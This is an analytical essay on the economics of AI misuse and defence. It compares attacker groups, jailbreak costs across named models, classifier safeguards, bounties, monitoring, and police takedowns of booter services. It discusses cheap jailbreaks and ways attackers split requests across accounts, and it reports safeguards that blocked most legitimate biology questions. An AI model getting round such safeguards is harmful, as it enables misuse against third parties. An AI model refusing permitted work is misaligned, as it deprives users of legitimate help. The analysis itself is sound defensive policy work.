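Models have improved a great deal since the trial. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but doesn't think it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic was less certain of this limit for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and believes that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

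These judgments come from tests before release, which don't directly measure whether a novice would succeed in the lab. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons depends mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. Such exercises can reveal bad advice, but their results depend on who takes part. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would give better evidence about novices.

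People with some training may benefit first, because they can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the physical work. In Anthropic's tests with 33 biologists who had doctorates or similar expertise, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. The most worrying attacker may therefore be a trained person acting alone, who is more skilled than a novice and doesn't have a state's reasons to be cautious.

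There is very little evidence about such people. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, discusses such an attack as a future possibility and observes that AI developers and government institutes now treat the danger as credible.

If newer models do help novices and trained people in the laboratory, cheap biology jailbreaks and open-weight models will both be much more dangerous than they would have been in 2025. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind closed ones in biology too, then within a year of Mythos 5.1's release anyone will be able to download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards at little cost.

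The table compares the groups as of late 2026. It lists hacking and mass-casualty attacks by lone attackers separately because the obstacles are so different.

| Group | Binding constraint | Break cost as a share of the total | Effect of a cheaper jailbreak | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Skill, and recognising the model's mistakes | Often large in money, small compared with the skill required | Small for profitable crime, larger for vandalism; small for biology with 2025 models, uncertain with newer ones | Moderate: one randomised trial in biology, mostly single cases in cybercrime |
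| Organised criminals | Staff, cashing out and trust | Very small | Small; cheaper labour matters more and makes smaller victims worth attacking | Moderate: several detailed cases, but no reliable rate |
| Lone ideological attackers, hacking | Time and technical help | Small with stolen access or a weakly guarded model, otherwise large for a small budget | Moderate, because they don't need to cash out | Weak: one detailed case |
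| Lone ideological attackers, mass casualties | Expertise, materials and laboratory work | Modest, but it can stop an attempt early | Probably small for most, possibly decisive for a trained person | Very weak: tests of planning, but no known major attack |
| States | Experts' time and the risk of exposure | Negligible | Very small; a more capable model matters more | Moderate for espionage, weak for biological weapons |

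## Why does defence cost more than attack?

Defenders often spend far more on stopping attacks than attackers spend or earn. This was true of ordinary cybercrime before criminals had AI models, and the safeguards on frontier models add further costs.

### The gap in ordinary cybercrime

In 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, made what they believe was the first systematic estimate of who pays for cybercrime. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for it after an earlier report, which put the annual cost to the country at £27 billion, met widespread disbelief. They distinguish four amounts:

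- Criminal revenue is what the criminals take in.
- Direct losses are what victims lose, including the time they spend sorting things out.
- Indirect losses fall on society in general, for example when people stop banking online because they are afraid of fraud.
- Defence costs include antivirus software, spam filters and police work, as well as inconvenience, such as missing an important email because a filter mistook it for spam.

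To get the total cost to society, Anderson and colleagues add up everything except criminal revenue, because victims' losses already include the stolen money.

Whether defence costs more than attack depends on the crime. Defences against tax and welfare fraud cost much less than the criminals steal, and defences against payment card fraud cost about as much as the losses. Newer crimes such as fake antivirus software earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars a year per citizen, while indirect losses and defence costs came to at least ten times that.

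The most extreme case is a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam, about 370 times as much. This exaggerates the gap, because the $1 billion also went towards stopping everyone else's spam. A third of that spending, in line with the botnet's share of spam, would be about 120 times its earnings. Other criminals also made money from the spam, which advertised knock-off medicines. Anderson and colleagues estimate that patent-infringing medicines earned criminals $288 million a year worldwide, which is still less than a third of what was probably spent on preventing spam.

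A gap like this doesn't prove that the defenders wasted their money, because spam would have earned its senders more without filters. The spending was wasteful only if a cheaper measure would have worked as well, and Anderson and colleagues think arresting the spammers would have.

Their worldwide estimates for general defences and clean-up show how little of the money went to the police:

| Type of cost | Estimate per year |
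|---|---|
| Users cleaning up infected computers | $10 billion |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion |
| Software makers developing patches | $1 billion |
| Law enforcement | $400 million |
| Internet providers cleaning up infections | $40 million |

The two largest figures are very rough. Anderson and colleagues scaled up a cautious British guess to get the first, and set the second equal to it because they lacked better data. They expect only the order of magnitude to be right.

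The same imbalance holds for a single infected computer. In its first year, a German call centre spent about €2 million, including set-up costs, and told 315,518 people that their computers belonged to a botnet. That is about €6 per person. Criminals charged $130 to infect 1,000 American computers, or 13 cents each. A criminal who lost a computer to the clean-up could therefore replace it for a small fraction of what the call centre had spent per person. Later notifications would have been cheaper because the centre was already set up, but probably not as cheap as 13 cents. Botnets are also cheap to run because the computers' owners pay for hardware, electricity and repairs.

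Little had changed when the group revised its estimates in 2019. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reports that the new computer crimes still cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind online crime cost tens of dollars. In *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), one of the researchers, estimates that ransomware earned criminals $16 million from 2015 to 2017 and caused losses several orders of magnitude larger. The true ratio is uncertain because the revenue figure may be much too low. Biasini estimated that users of the Angler exploit kit alone made about $60 million a year from ransomware.

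Australian individuals, by contrast, spent less on prevention in 2019 than they lost directly. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals*, based on a survey of 11,840 adults, puts direct losses at 1.9 billion Australian dollars, prevention at 1.4 billion and dealing with the consequences at 597 million. But the survey covered only individuals, so it left out spending by companies and police, which accounts for much of the gap in the British researchers' figures.

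### What safeguards cost an AI developer

Safeguards raise an AI developer's computing costs because classifiers must check every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system that used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer as it was generated. The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

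*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then cut this cost sharply. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This made it harder to hide a dangerous answer in a private code, but it cost 50% more than the old design. Next, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. Finally, it replaced the cheaper classifier with a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already calculates. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on only about 5.5% of the traffic.

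| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, expensive classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the old classifier design adds 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest adds about 0.8%. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay about $8 million for the newest classifiers instead of $237 million for the old ones. The cheapest design was also the hardest to break in Anthropic's tests, so better protection doesn't always need more computing power.

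Testing also costs money. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 to outsiders who spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the early classifiers, or about $20 an hour. That rate is low for skilled work because the programme paid mainly for successful attacks, and most attempts failed. By a rough estimate, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 cost about $1 million, ten times as much.

Staff may well be the largest expense, but developers don't seem to publish what they spend on it. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards before it released Fable 5, and it has set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night. Keeping even one person on duty all the time takes at least four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours.

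### Harmless requests that get blocked

A classifier scores each conversation and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype, tuned for security, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

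The newest design refuses 0.05% of traffic, down from 0.38% for the old design. Little of that drop comes from the new design itself, because the old design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of it.

Even a classifier that refuses very few requests makes many mistakes, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a developer receives a billion requests a day, 1,000 of which are real attempts at serious misuse. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of all requests and catches 95% of the real attempts blocks 500,000 requests a day, of which only 950 are dangerous. It stops about 525 harmless requests for every dangerous one. If each mistaken refusal wastes two minutes, users lose more than 16,000 hours a day.

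Safeguards can make a model much less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than earlier models, and at launch its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. A weaker Claude model answered these instead, so most users got a worse answer rather than none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The effect was slight on a test of longer tasks, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. Its overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

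In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. At least that share of the requests originally diverted must have been questions that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer, such as how to interpret a lab result. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

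The company could have built the narrower filter before launch, but says this would have delayed the model by weeks or months. During that time, nobody could have used Fable 5, even for programming and other work unrelated to biology. Launching with the broader filter was reasonable if the extra weeks of access were worth more than the frustration of biologists and patients.

Better classifiers can't eliminate mistaken blocks entirely, because a harmless project and a dangerous one may require the same information. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work. Anthropic has begun giving verified life scientists access to other Claude models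 with looser safeguards, which prevents some mistaken blocks but requires checking who people are.

Developers also lose customers when their safeguards block legitimate requests. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, reports that defenders are frustrated too, with security researchers complaining that the safeguards make public models nearly useless for their work. A safeguard against hacking can therefore raise the cost of protecting other people's software.

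### What the victims of attacks pay

A company has to protect its systems all year, while an attacker can choose when to try. The Tech Trenches blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* compares the 28 cents it cost an AI model to solve one attack task in a test with the price of one unit of continuous AI-assisted defence from Microsoft, about $35,000 a year. The post acknowledges that these figures measure different things, and it reports the prices second-hand. A fairer comparison would divide the annual cost of defence by the number of attempted attacks. A company that faced 125,000 attempts a year would pay 28 cents per attempt, the same as the attacker, while one that faced ten would pay $3,500. Continuous defence is therefore expensive per attempt mainly for organisations that are seldom attacked.

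Patching has also become more urgent. Surnow writes that the time between the announcement of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. An organisation that takes 50 days to install a critical patch would have been safe from the typical attack in 2018. It would now be exposed for more than 48 days, or more than 23 if it patched twice as fast. Attackers never use most flaws, but the organisation can't easily tell in advance which ones they will use.

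Faster patching also costs money, because companies must test each patch in case it breaks something and then interrupt people's work to install it. Anderson and colleagues cite a Google employee's estimate that restarting the company's workstations after one kind of update cost over $1 million in lost work. Updating weekly instead of monthly would incur that cost more than four times as often.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organisations that spend very little on security because they assume nobody has much reason to attack them. Cheap AI labour undermines this assumption by making smaller victims profitable. Catching up with today's best-defended companies wouldn't be enough, because attackers will also find and use flaws sooner. The paper predicts that many of these organisations will spend more only after they suffer substantial damage.

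After a data breach that cost the credit-reporting company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term and at least $575 million in legal settlements, a court ordered it to spend at least $1 billion on better security, according to Surnow.

### Losses that fall on other people

Many people harmed by an attack had no say in the defences. A patient whose records leak didn't choose the hospital's software, and a company that loses its data to a jailbroken model may never have been a customer of the model's developer. Economists call such costs externalities, and Anderson and colleagues give them as one reason cybercrime is so expensive. For example, the owner of a badly protected computer may hardly notice that it is sending spam to other people.

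Externalities can lead a developer to reject safeguards that are worth their price. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million in losses, but the developer would bear only 10% of those losses through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The developer would be spending $10 million to save itself $5 million, so if it considers only its own profit, it won't buy the safeguard, even though society would gain a net $40 million.

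The developer also bears only part of the harm from blocking harmless requests, which could in principle make its safeguards too strict. But customers can complain and switch to another model, whereas future victims usually don't know they will be harmed. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to make safeguards too weak. Fable 5 is a counterexample, since Anthropic accepted losing some business for a larger safety margin. The US government's order in June 2026 also showed that a developer can lose access to its customers over a jailbreak that caused no reported harm.

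The law could make companies pay for more of the harm, but it is unclear who is liable. Surnow notes that customers and governments usually sue the company that was attacked. There is little precedent for suing the maker of the faulty software, and it is unsettled whether AI developers are liable when people misuse their models. She expects the heaviest losses to fall on small and foreign firms, which have less money for security and less access to the best defensive models. For the first two months after Anthropic introduced Mythos, only about 50 organisations could use it, and when access later expanded to about 200, it still favoured large multinationals. Her forecast is plausible but hard to check, because small firms' losses rarely make the news.

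### When defenders have the advantage

Defence can be cheap per person when one organisation protects many people. If a developer with 100 million users spends $1 million on blocking a jailbreak, the cost is one cent per user. Large email providers such as Google and Microsoft have spread the cost of spam filtering this way for years, because each can improve one filter for all its customers. Anderson and colleagues expected spam to drive people towards these providers.

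Large defenders can also see more of an attacker's activity than a company defending its own network, which sees only the attacks aimed at itself. Suppose an attacker spreads 1,000 suspicious requests evenly across 100 accounts. Ten requests may not be enough to get an account banned, but a developer that compares accounts can notice 1,000 similar requests.

Payment fraud is good evidence that these advantages matter. It more than doubled in value between the 2012 and 2019 studies, but fell slightly as a share of all payments. Clayton credits better analysis of transactions and chip-and-PIN cards.

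Defenders can also use AI models to find flaws before attackers do. According to figures from Anthropic that Surnow cites, large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and together found over 10,000 within a month. A fix stops every attacker from using the flaw, provided users install it.

How much this helps depends on how many flaws remain. If a program has k flaws and an attacker has a chance a of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is

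1 − (1 − a)^k.

This table uses invented values for a program that starts with 100 flaws:

| Flaws left after the defender's search | Attacker finds each with a 5% chance | Attacker finds each with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

Fixing half of the flaws hardly helps because the attacker needs only one, but fixing 99 of them helps a great deal, even against an attacker with a much better model. When the defender has fixed nothing, the attacker is already almost certain to succeed, so a better model adds almost nothing to the attacker's chances and the defender has more to gain from AI.

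The attacker, by contrast, has more to gain from AI when a network has several layers of defence, because the defender starts far ahead. Some companies check every user again at each step, so that a single stolen password doesn't open everything. If an attacker must get through four layers and has a 30% chance at each, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 60%, the attack succeeds 13% of the time, 16 times as often. In both cases AI narrows the gap between the two sides, as long as both use it equally well.

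Finding a flaw is only the first step in defence, because somebody still has to write the patch, test it and install it. A developer of a hosted model can do all this centrally, and a large software company can do most of it. A small firm that runs old software with nobody to maintain it gets few of the benefits, while its attackers can use the newest model they can afford or jailbreak. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan small firms' networks for them, without giving the firms direct access to the most capable models. The firms would share the cost of the model and the experts.

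## Which defensive spending reduces risk most?

AI developers, software companies, banks and police can all spend money on defending against the same attackers. The best use of a limited budget depends on marginal risk reduction, the fall in expected harm from the next unit of spending.

The return on additional spending can differ sharply from the average return. Suppose a developer's filter costs $10 million a year and prevents $100 million in harm, but spending another $1 million on it would prevent only $500,000. If the same $1 million would prevent $3 million in harm by helping hospitals update their software, it should go to the hospitals, even though the filter has the higher average return.

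### How much should a company spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied this rule to a company protecting a set of data. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss is v × L. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each further dollar helps less than the one before. The net benefit is

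(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates this with an invented manufacturer that spends in steps of $1 million. The example assumes that weak protection is easier to improve. Spending z million dollars cuts a 20% chance of a breach to 20%/(1 + z), a 60% chance to 60%/(1 + z)², and an 80% chance to 80%/(1 + z)³. These are the savings for three databases, each of which would cost $100 million to lose:

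| Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20m | $10.0m | $3.3m | $1.7m | $1.0m | $4m |
| 60% | $60m | $45.0m | $8.3m | $2.9m | $1.4m | $4m |
| 80% | $80m | $70.0m | $7.0m | $1.7m | $0.6m | $3m |

The most vulnerable database gets the least money because the first $2 million removes 96% of its risk. Gordon and Loeb also describe the opposite case, in which a very vulnerable database is so expensive to protect that the company should spend little or nothing on it.

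Their best-known result is that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. They proved this for two broad families of functions, one of which includes the functions in the example, S = v/(1 + z)^β. For these, the limit is easy to derive. Write u for 1 + z. At the best level of spending, v × L = u^(β+1)/β, so the company spends a share β(u − 1)/u^(β+1) of its expected loss. This share is largest when u = (β + 1)/β, where it equals

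(β/(β + 1))^(β+1).

That is 25% for β = 1 and 32% for β = 3, and it rises towards 1/e (about 37%) as β grows. Mathematicians have extended the limit to many other functions, though it fails for some.

The limit is a poor guide to spending on AI safeguards, mainly because the company in the economic model counts only its own losses. If misuse of an AI model causes $100 million in expected harm and the developer bears $10 million of it, the developer would spend at most $3.7 million. A later version of the economic model includes everyone's losses, which raises the limit to $37 million.

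Gordon and Loeb also say their model isn't meant for public assets or catastrophic losses, so it doesn't cover biological weapons. They assume that even a small investment lowers the risk a little. That assumption can fail for AI safeguards, because attackers choose which AI model to use.

### Strengthening the weakest model

An attacker who can use any of several models will choose the one that costs least in total to break, access and run. Suppose two models are equally useful and cost the same to access and run, but one costs $58 to break and the other about $14,000, which are FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. If the developer of the harder-to-break model doubles its break cost to $28,000, the attacker still pays $58 to break the other one. If the developer of the easier-to-break model instead raises its break cost to $14,000, the lowest break cost rises about 240-fold.

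The ratio is rough because $58 is an average and $14,000 is a statistical minimum. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first confirmed jailbreak. On that measure, raising the cost for Grok 4.5 to the same minimum would make chemical weapons jailbreaks about 140 times as expensive and cyberattack jailbreaks about 70 times as expensive.

In practice the attacker has more than two options. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278, the effect of spending looks like this:

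| Change | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Strongest models | Attacker's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $58 | $278 | $14,000 | $58 |
| Strengthen only the strongest | $58 | $278 | $28,000 | $58 |
| Strengthen only Gemini | $58 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $58 |
| Strengthen only Grok | $14,000 | $278 | $14,000 | $278 |
| Strengthen both Grok and Gemini | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |

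Google acting alone would not hinder this attacker, and xAI acting alone would raise the price of an attack only about fivefold. Most of the benefit requires both companies to act, which is the economic argument for a minimum standard that covers every developer.

FAR.AI has proposed such a standard for cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons. It requires a model to withstand known jailbreaks, and combinations of them, that an attacker can find cheaply by automated search. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with published methods that others already use in their products. They recommend several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's private reasoning, and classifiers applied to its internal signals.

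Layers of defense help most when they miss different attacks. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks because the same disguise works against each of them, 10% still get through. A second text filter may therefore add less protection than a classifier that monitors the model's internal signals.

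The standard should be fairly cheap to meet, since the most efficient classifiers add less than 1% to the cost of running a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, withstood every jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. But Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement, so a company starting now may need time as well as money. A developer could also train its model to pass the test without making it much safer against new attacks. The standard currently leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these attacks are among the most effective.

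The standard makes the most difference for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet, since attackers can otherwise switch to one of those.

### When only one model can do the task

If only the strongest model can do what the attacker needs, the cost of the attack depends on that model's safeguards, and weak safeguards on other models don't matter. In many real cases they matter somewhat, because a weaker model can do the task, but less reliably.

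Suppose a thief hopes to steal $10,000. A weaker model gives a 10% chance of success and costs $58 to break, so the expected profit is $942 before other costs. A stronger model gives a 30% chance, so the expected profit is $3,000 minus the cost of breaking it. The thief will choose the stronger model if breaking it costs less than $2,058. Raising that cost from $1,000 to $2,100 would make the thief switch to the weaker model, cutting the chance of success from 30% to 10%. Raising it further to $14,000 would have no more effect on this thief. But a thief who hopes to steal $100,000 would pay up to $20,058 to break the stronger model, so developers need the strongest safeguards against attackers with the most to gain.

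A developer can also withhold a new model from the public. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A pause stops outsiders from using a new ability, however much they spend, unless they steal the model or gain access through an approved user. It also costs Anthropic revenue and keeps the model from legitimate users, including people who would use it to fix software.

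The pause protects people for as long as it lasts, provided no rival offers the same abilities. If a rival releases an equally capable model that costs $58 to break, the pause itself prevents almost no misuse, though better filters would still be useful afterwards. The pause also doesn't prevent misuse of models that are already public, and nobody has measured how much harm it does prevent.

### Turning delay into a risk estimate

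To decide what stronger safeguards are worth, a developer has to estimate how much harm they would prevent. Clymer and colleagues propose doing this by measuring how much delay the safeguards cause. Testers try to get answers to a set of requests like those an attacker would need. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests had been answered after a given time. The developer combines these curves with experts' estimates of how long real attackers would keep trying.

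Clymer and colleagues apply this to novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. In the following invented example, half of these people give up after one month, 30% after three months and 20% after a year. The table shows their chances of success:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No model | Unguarded model | Safeguards add 2 months | Safeguards add 4 months |
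|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 5% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Average | | 1.3% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.7% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion in damage from each success, the expected annual harm is $130 million without the model and $580 million with an unguarded one. Safeguards that delay attackers by two months reduce it by $240 million, to $340 million. Another two months reduce it by only $70 million more, to $270 million, because the impatient attackers have already given up and those willing to spend a year lose only part of their time.

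The method also shows how quickly a developer has to respond when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A developer that could restore its safeguards within one month would have acted in time. A fast response can make up for some weakness in the safeguards, but it wouldn't do so against a cyberattack that takes two days.

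A developer using this method compares the harm with its model to the harm without it, so the result depends on what else attackers can use. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with no safeguards. Each can truthfully argue that its model adds no harm, because attackers would otherwise use the other one. Together, the two models add $450 million a year in harm in the example. This estimate suits a company alone at the frontier, but when several companies offer similar models, a regulator would need to assess them together.

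### Accounts and monitoring

Identity checks can raise the cost of finding a jailbreak without making the model harder to break. An attacker who loses 26 accounts while searching for a jailbreak pays $260 at $10 per account, but $5,200 if identity checks raise the price to $200 per account.

Stolen accounts weaken this effect. Dealers pay thieves up to $35 for a Claude login, so even at twice that price, 26 logins would cost the attacker $1,820. A developer that makes accounts harder to open therefore also has to make them harder to steal, or attackers will switch to stolen ones.

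Much of the burden of identity checks falls on honest users. If 100 million people each spend two minutes proving who they are, they lose more than 3 million hours. Checking only 100,000 people who want help with virology or hacking would take about 3,300 hours. Vetting only people who want access for risky work therefore saves users a lot of time, and it lets the developer keep strict filters for the public. But small firms and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify.

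Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to test identity checks, but no developer seems to have published such a test, so how much these checks help is a matter of judgment.

Comparing activity across conversations and accounts helps against attackers who already have many accounts. Timm and colleagues advise developers to consider the whole conversation, because an attacker can split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking messages. The attacker can also send those messages from different accounts.

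Monitoring helps most against jailbreaks that many people share. For a $20,000 jailbreak, monitoring that exposes one use in 100 instead of one in 10,000 raises the minimum cost per use from $2 to $200. To get the same increase without better monitoring, the developer would have to make the jailbreak cost $2 million to find. Monitoring requires staff and stored data, and some customers will object to the loss of privacy. Developers' reports of banned accounts show that monitoring catches some serious attackers, but nobody outside those companies knows how many it misses.

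### Paying for jailbreaks

A bounty gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them to the developer. Suppose criminals would have used a jailbreak in 100 attacks a day for 50 days, and a $20,000 bounty lets the developer block it after five days. The bounty prevents 4,500 uses at a cost of $4.44 each. If only one in ten reported jailbreaks would have reached criminals, the cost rises to about $44 per use, which is still low if some of those uses would have caused serious harm.

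The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It updates its safeguards every day, so anyone else who bought the same jailbreak would soon find it useless. But paying generously could encourage more people to look for jailbreaks, and some of them may sell to criminals first.

Existing programmes capture only part of this benefit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they accept only approved participants, who must promise to keep their findings secret. The promise doesn't clearly allow them to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of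 Fable 5 lets anybody take part, tell other companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but it doesn't pay.

Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work and aren't suited to a reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. They also suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help somebody sue them.

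Their main proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, judge how serious they are, warn every affected developer at once and pay the finder from a shared fund. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre. A clearinghouse would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since one payment could protect all of them. The proposal is sensible, but the secrecy of current programmes makes it hard to say how many attacks a bounty prevents.

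### Cutting off the sellers

Bounties compete with criminal sellers for new jailbreaks. Police and payment companies can also attack the sellers' business, and research on spam is a good guide to where it is weakest. Around 2010, researchers traced the businesses behind spam by ordering the medicines, software and fake luxury goods it advertised. They judged each weak point by the cost of replacing what the business would lose, plus the sales it would miss in the meantime.

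Sellers could buy a new web address for under $1 and easily find another server, but bank accounts were much harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, and opening a new account to receive card payments took at least five days. A business that earns $1,000 a day would lose about $43 if it lost its web address for an hour, including the price of a new one, but $5,000 plus fees if it lost its payment account for five days. The researchers suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the few foreign banks involved. This was promising because so few banks handled the payments, but that didn't prove it would work.

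In 2017, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, websites that sell short attacks on other people's internet connections. Vu and colleagues report that the booters' revenue dropped significantly and that the booters switched to cryptocurrency. Many sellers of criminal AI services already take cryptocurrency, so closing payment accounts would probably hurt them less.

The resellers' suppliers may be a better target. A reseller of Claude or Grok has to get its answers from Anthropic, xAI or a cloud company, and any of them can close its accounts. But the reseller can buy stolen logins cheaply, so closing one account may interrupt sales for only a few hours. Finding and closing many linked accounts at once would cost the reseller more. Cloud companies could also make free credits harder to collect, which would remove the discount that some resellers depend on.

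### What takedowns achieved

Police have tried several times to shut down the booter market. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), examined early attempts, including the seizure of 15 web addresses in December 2018. Attacks fell significantly but recovered after a few weeks.

A much larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters. That was half of the booters then working. Vu and colleagues measured the effect with four sets of data:

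| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge's decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| The security company Netscout, attack type common among booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

Attacks fell by an estimated 20% to 40% overall, for at most about six weeks. One such operation a year would therefore prevent only about 2% to 5% of the year's attacks. Even this may be too high, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. When police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, the number of attacks didn't clearly change.

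Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, typically within a day, and 23 never did. All of those seized in May returned, typically within two days. Two booters that claimed over half of all attacks survived both rounds of seizures. But the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

Advertising was far cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The FBI and the National Crime Agency have since used this research to plan their operations, according to Collins (2019).

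The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and forum members later seemed more afraid of arrest. Fake AI services could have a similar effect on buyers, who already have trouble telling real sellers from scammers. However, this tactic raises legal questions about entrapment.

In slides about their study, Collier and colleagues also recommend targeting the people who manage booters' servers, whose work is tedious and low-status. Replacing blocked AI accounts every day may be equally unattractive.

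The Hacker News (2026) reports that police seized another 53 booter addresses in April 2026. The market had evidently survived, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that police can succeed without destroying it. If booters stop being an easy option for teenagers and serve only committed criminals, fewer people will be drawn in.

Warning adverts look like the best first purchase against criminal AI services because they are cheap and some of these services appear in ordinary search results. The adverts would probably influence curious beginners, as warnings about booter services did, but not experienced gangs, who already know that what they do is illegal.

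### Defences that work against any model

Updating software protects its owner whether the attacker uses Claude, a stolen account or no AI at all. The order of the updates matters a great deal because, for most types of software, a tenth of the flaws accounted for 90% of attacks. Patching one of those flaws would prevent, on average, 81 times as many attacks as patching one of the others. Organisations can't identify them perfectly, but scores that predict which flaws attackers will use can help.

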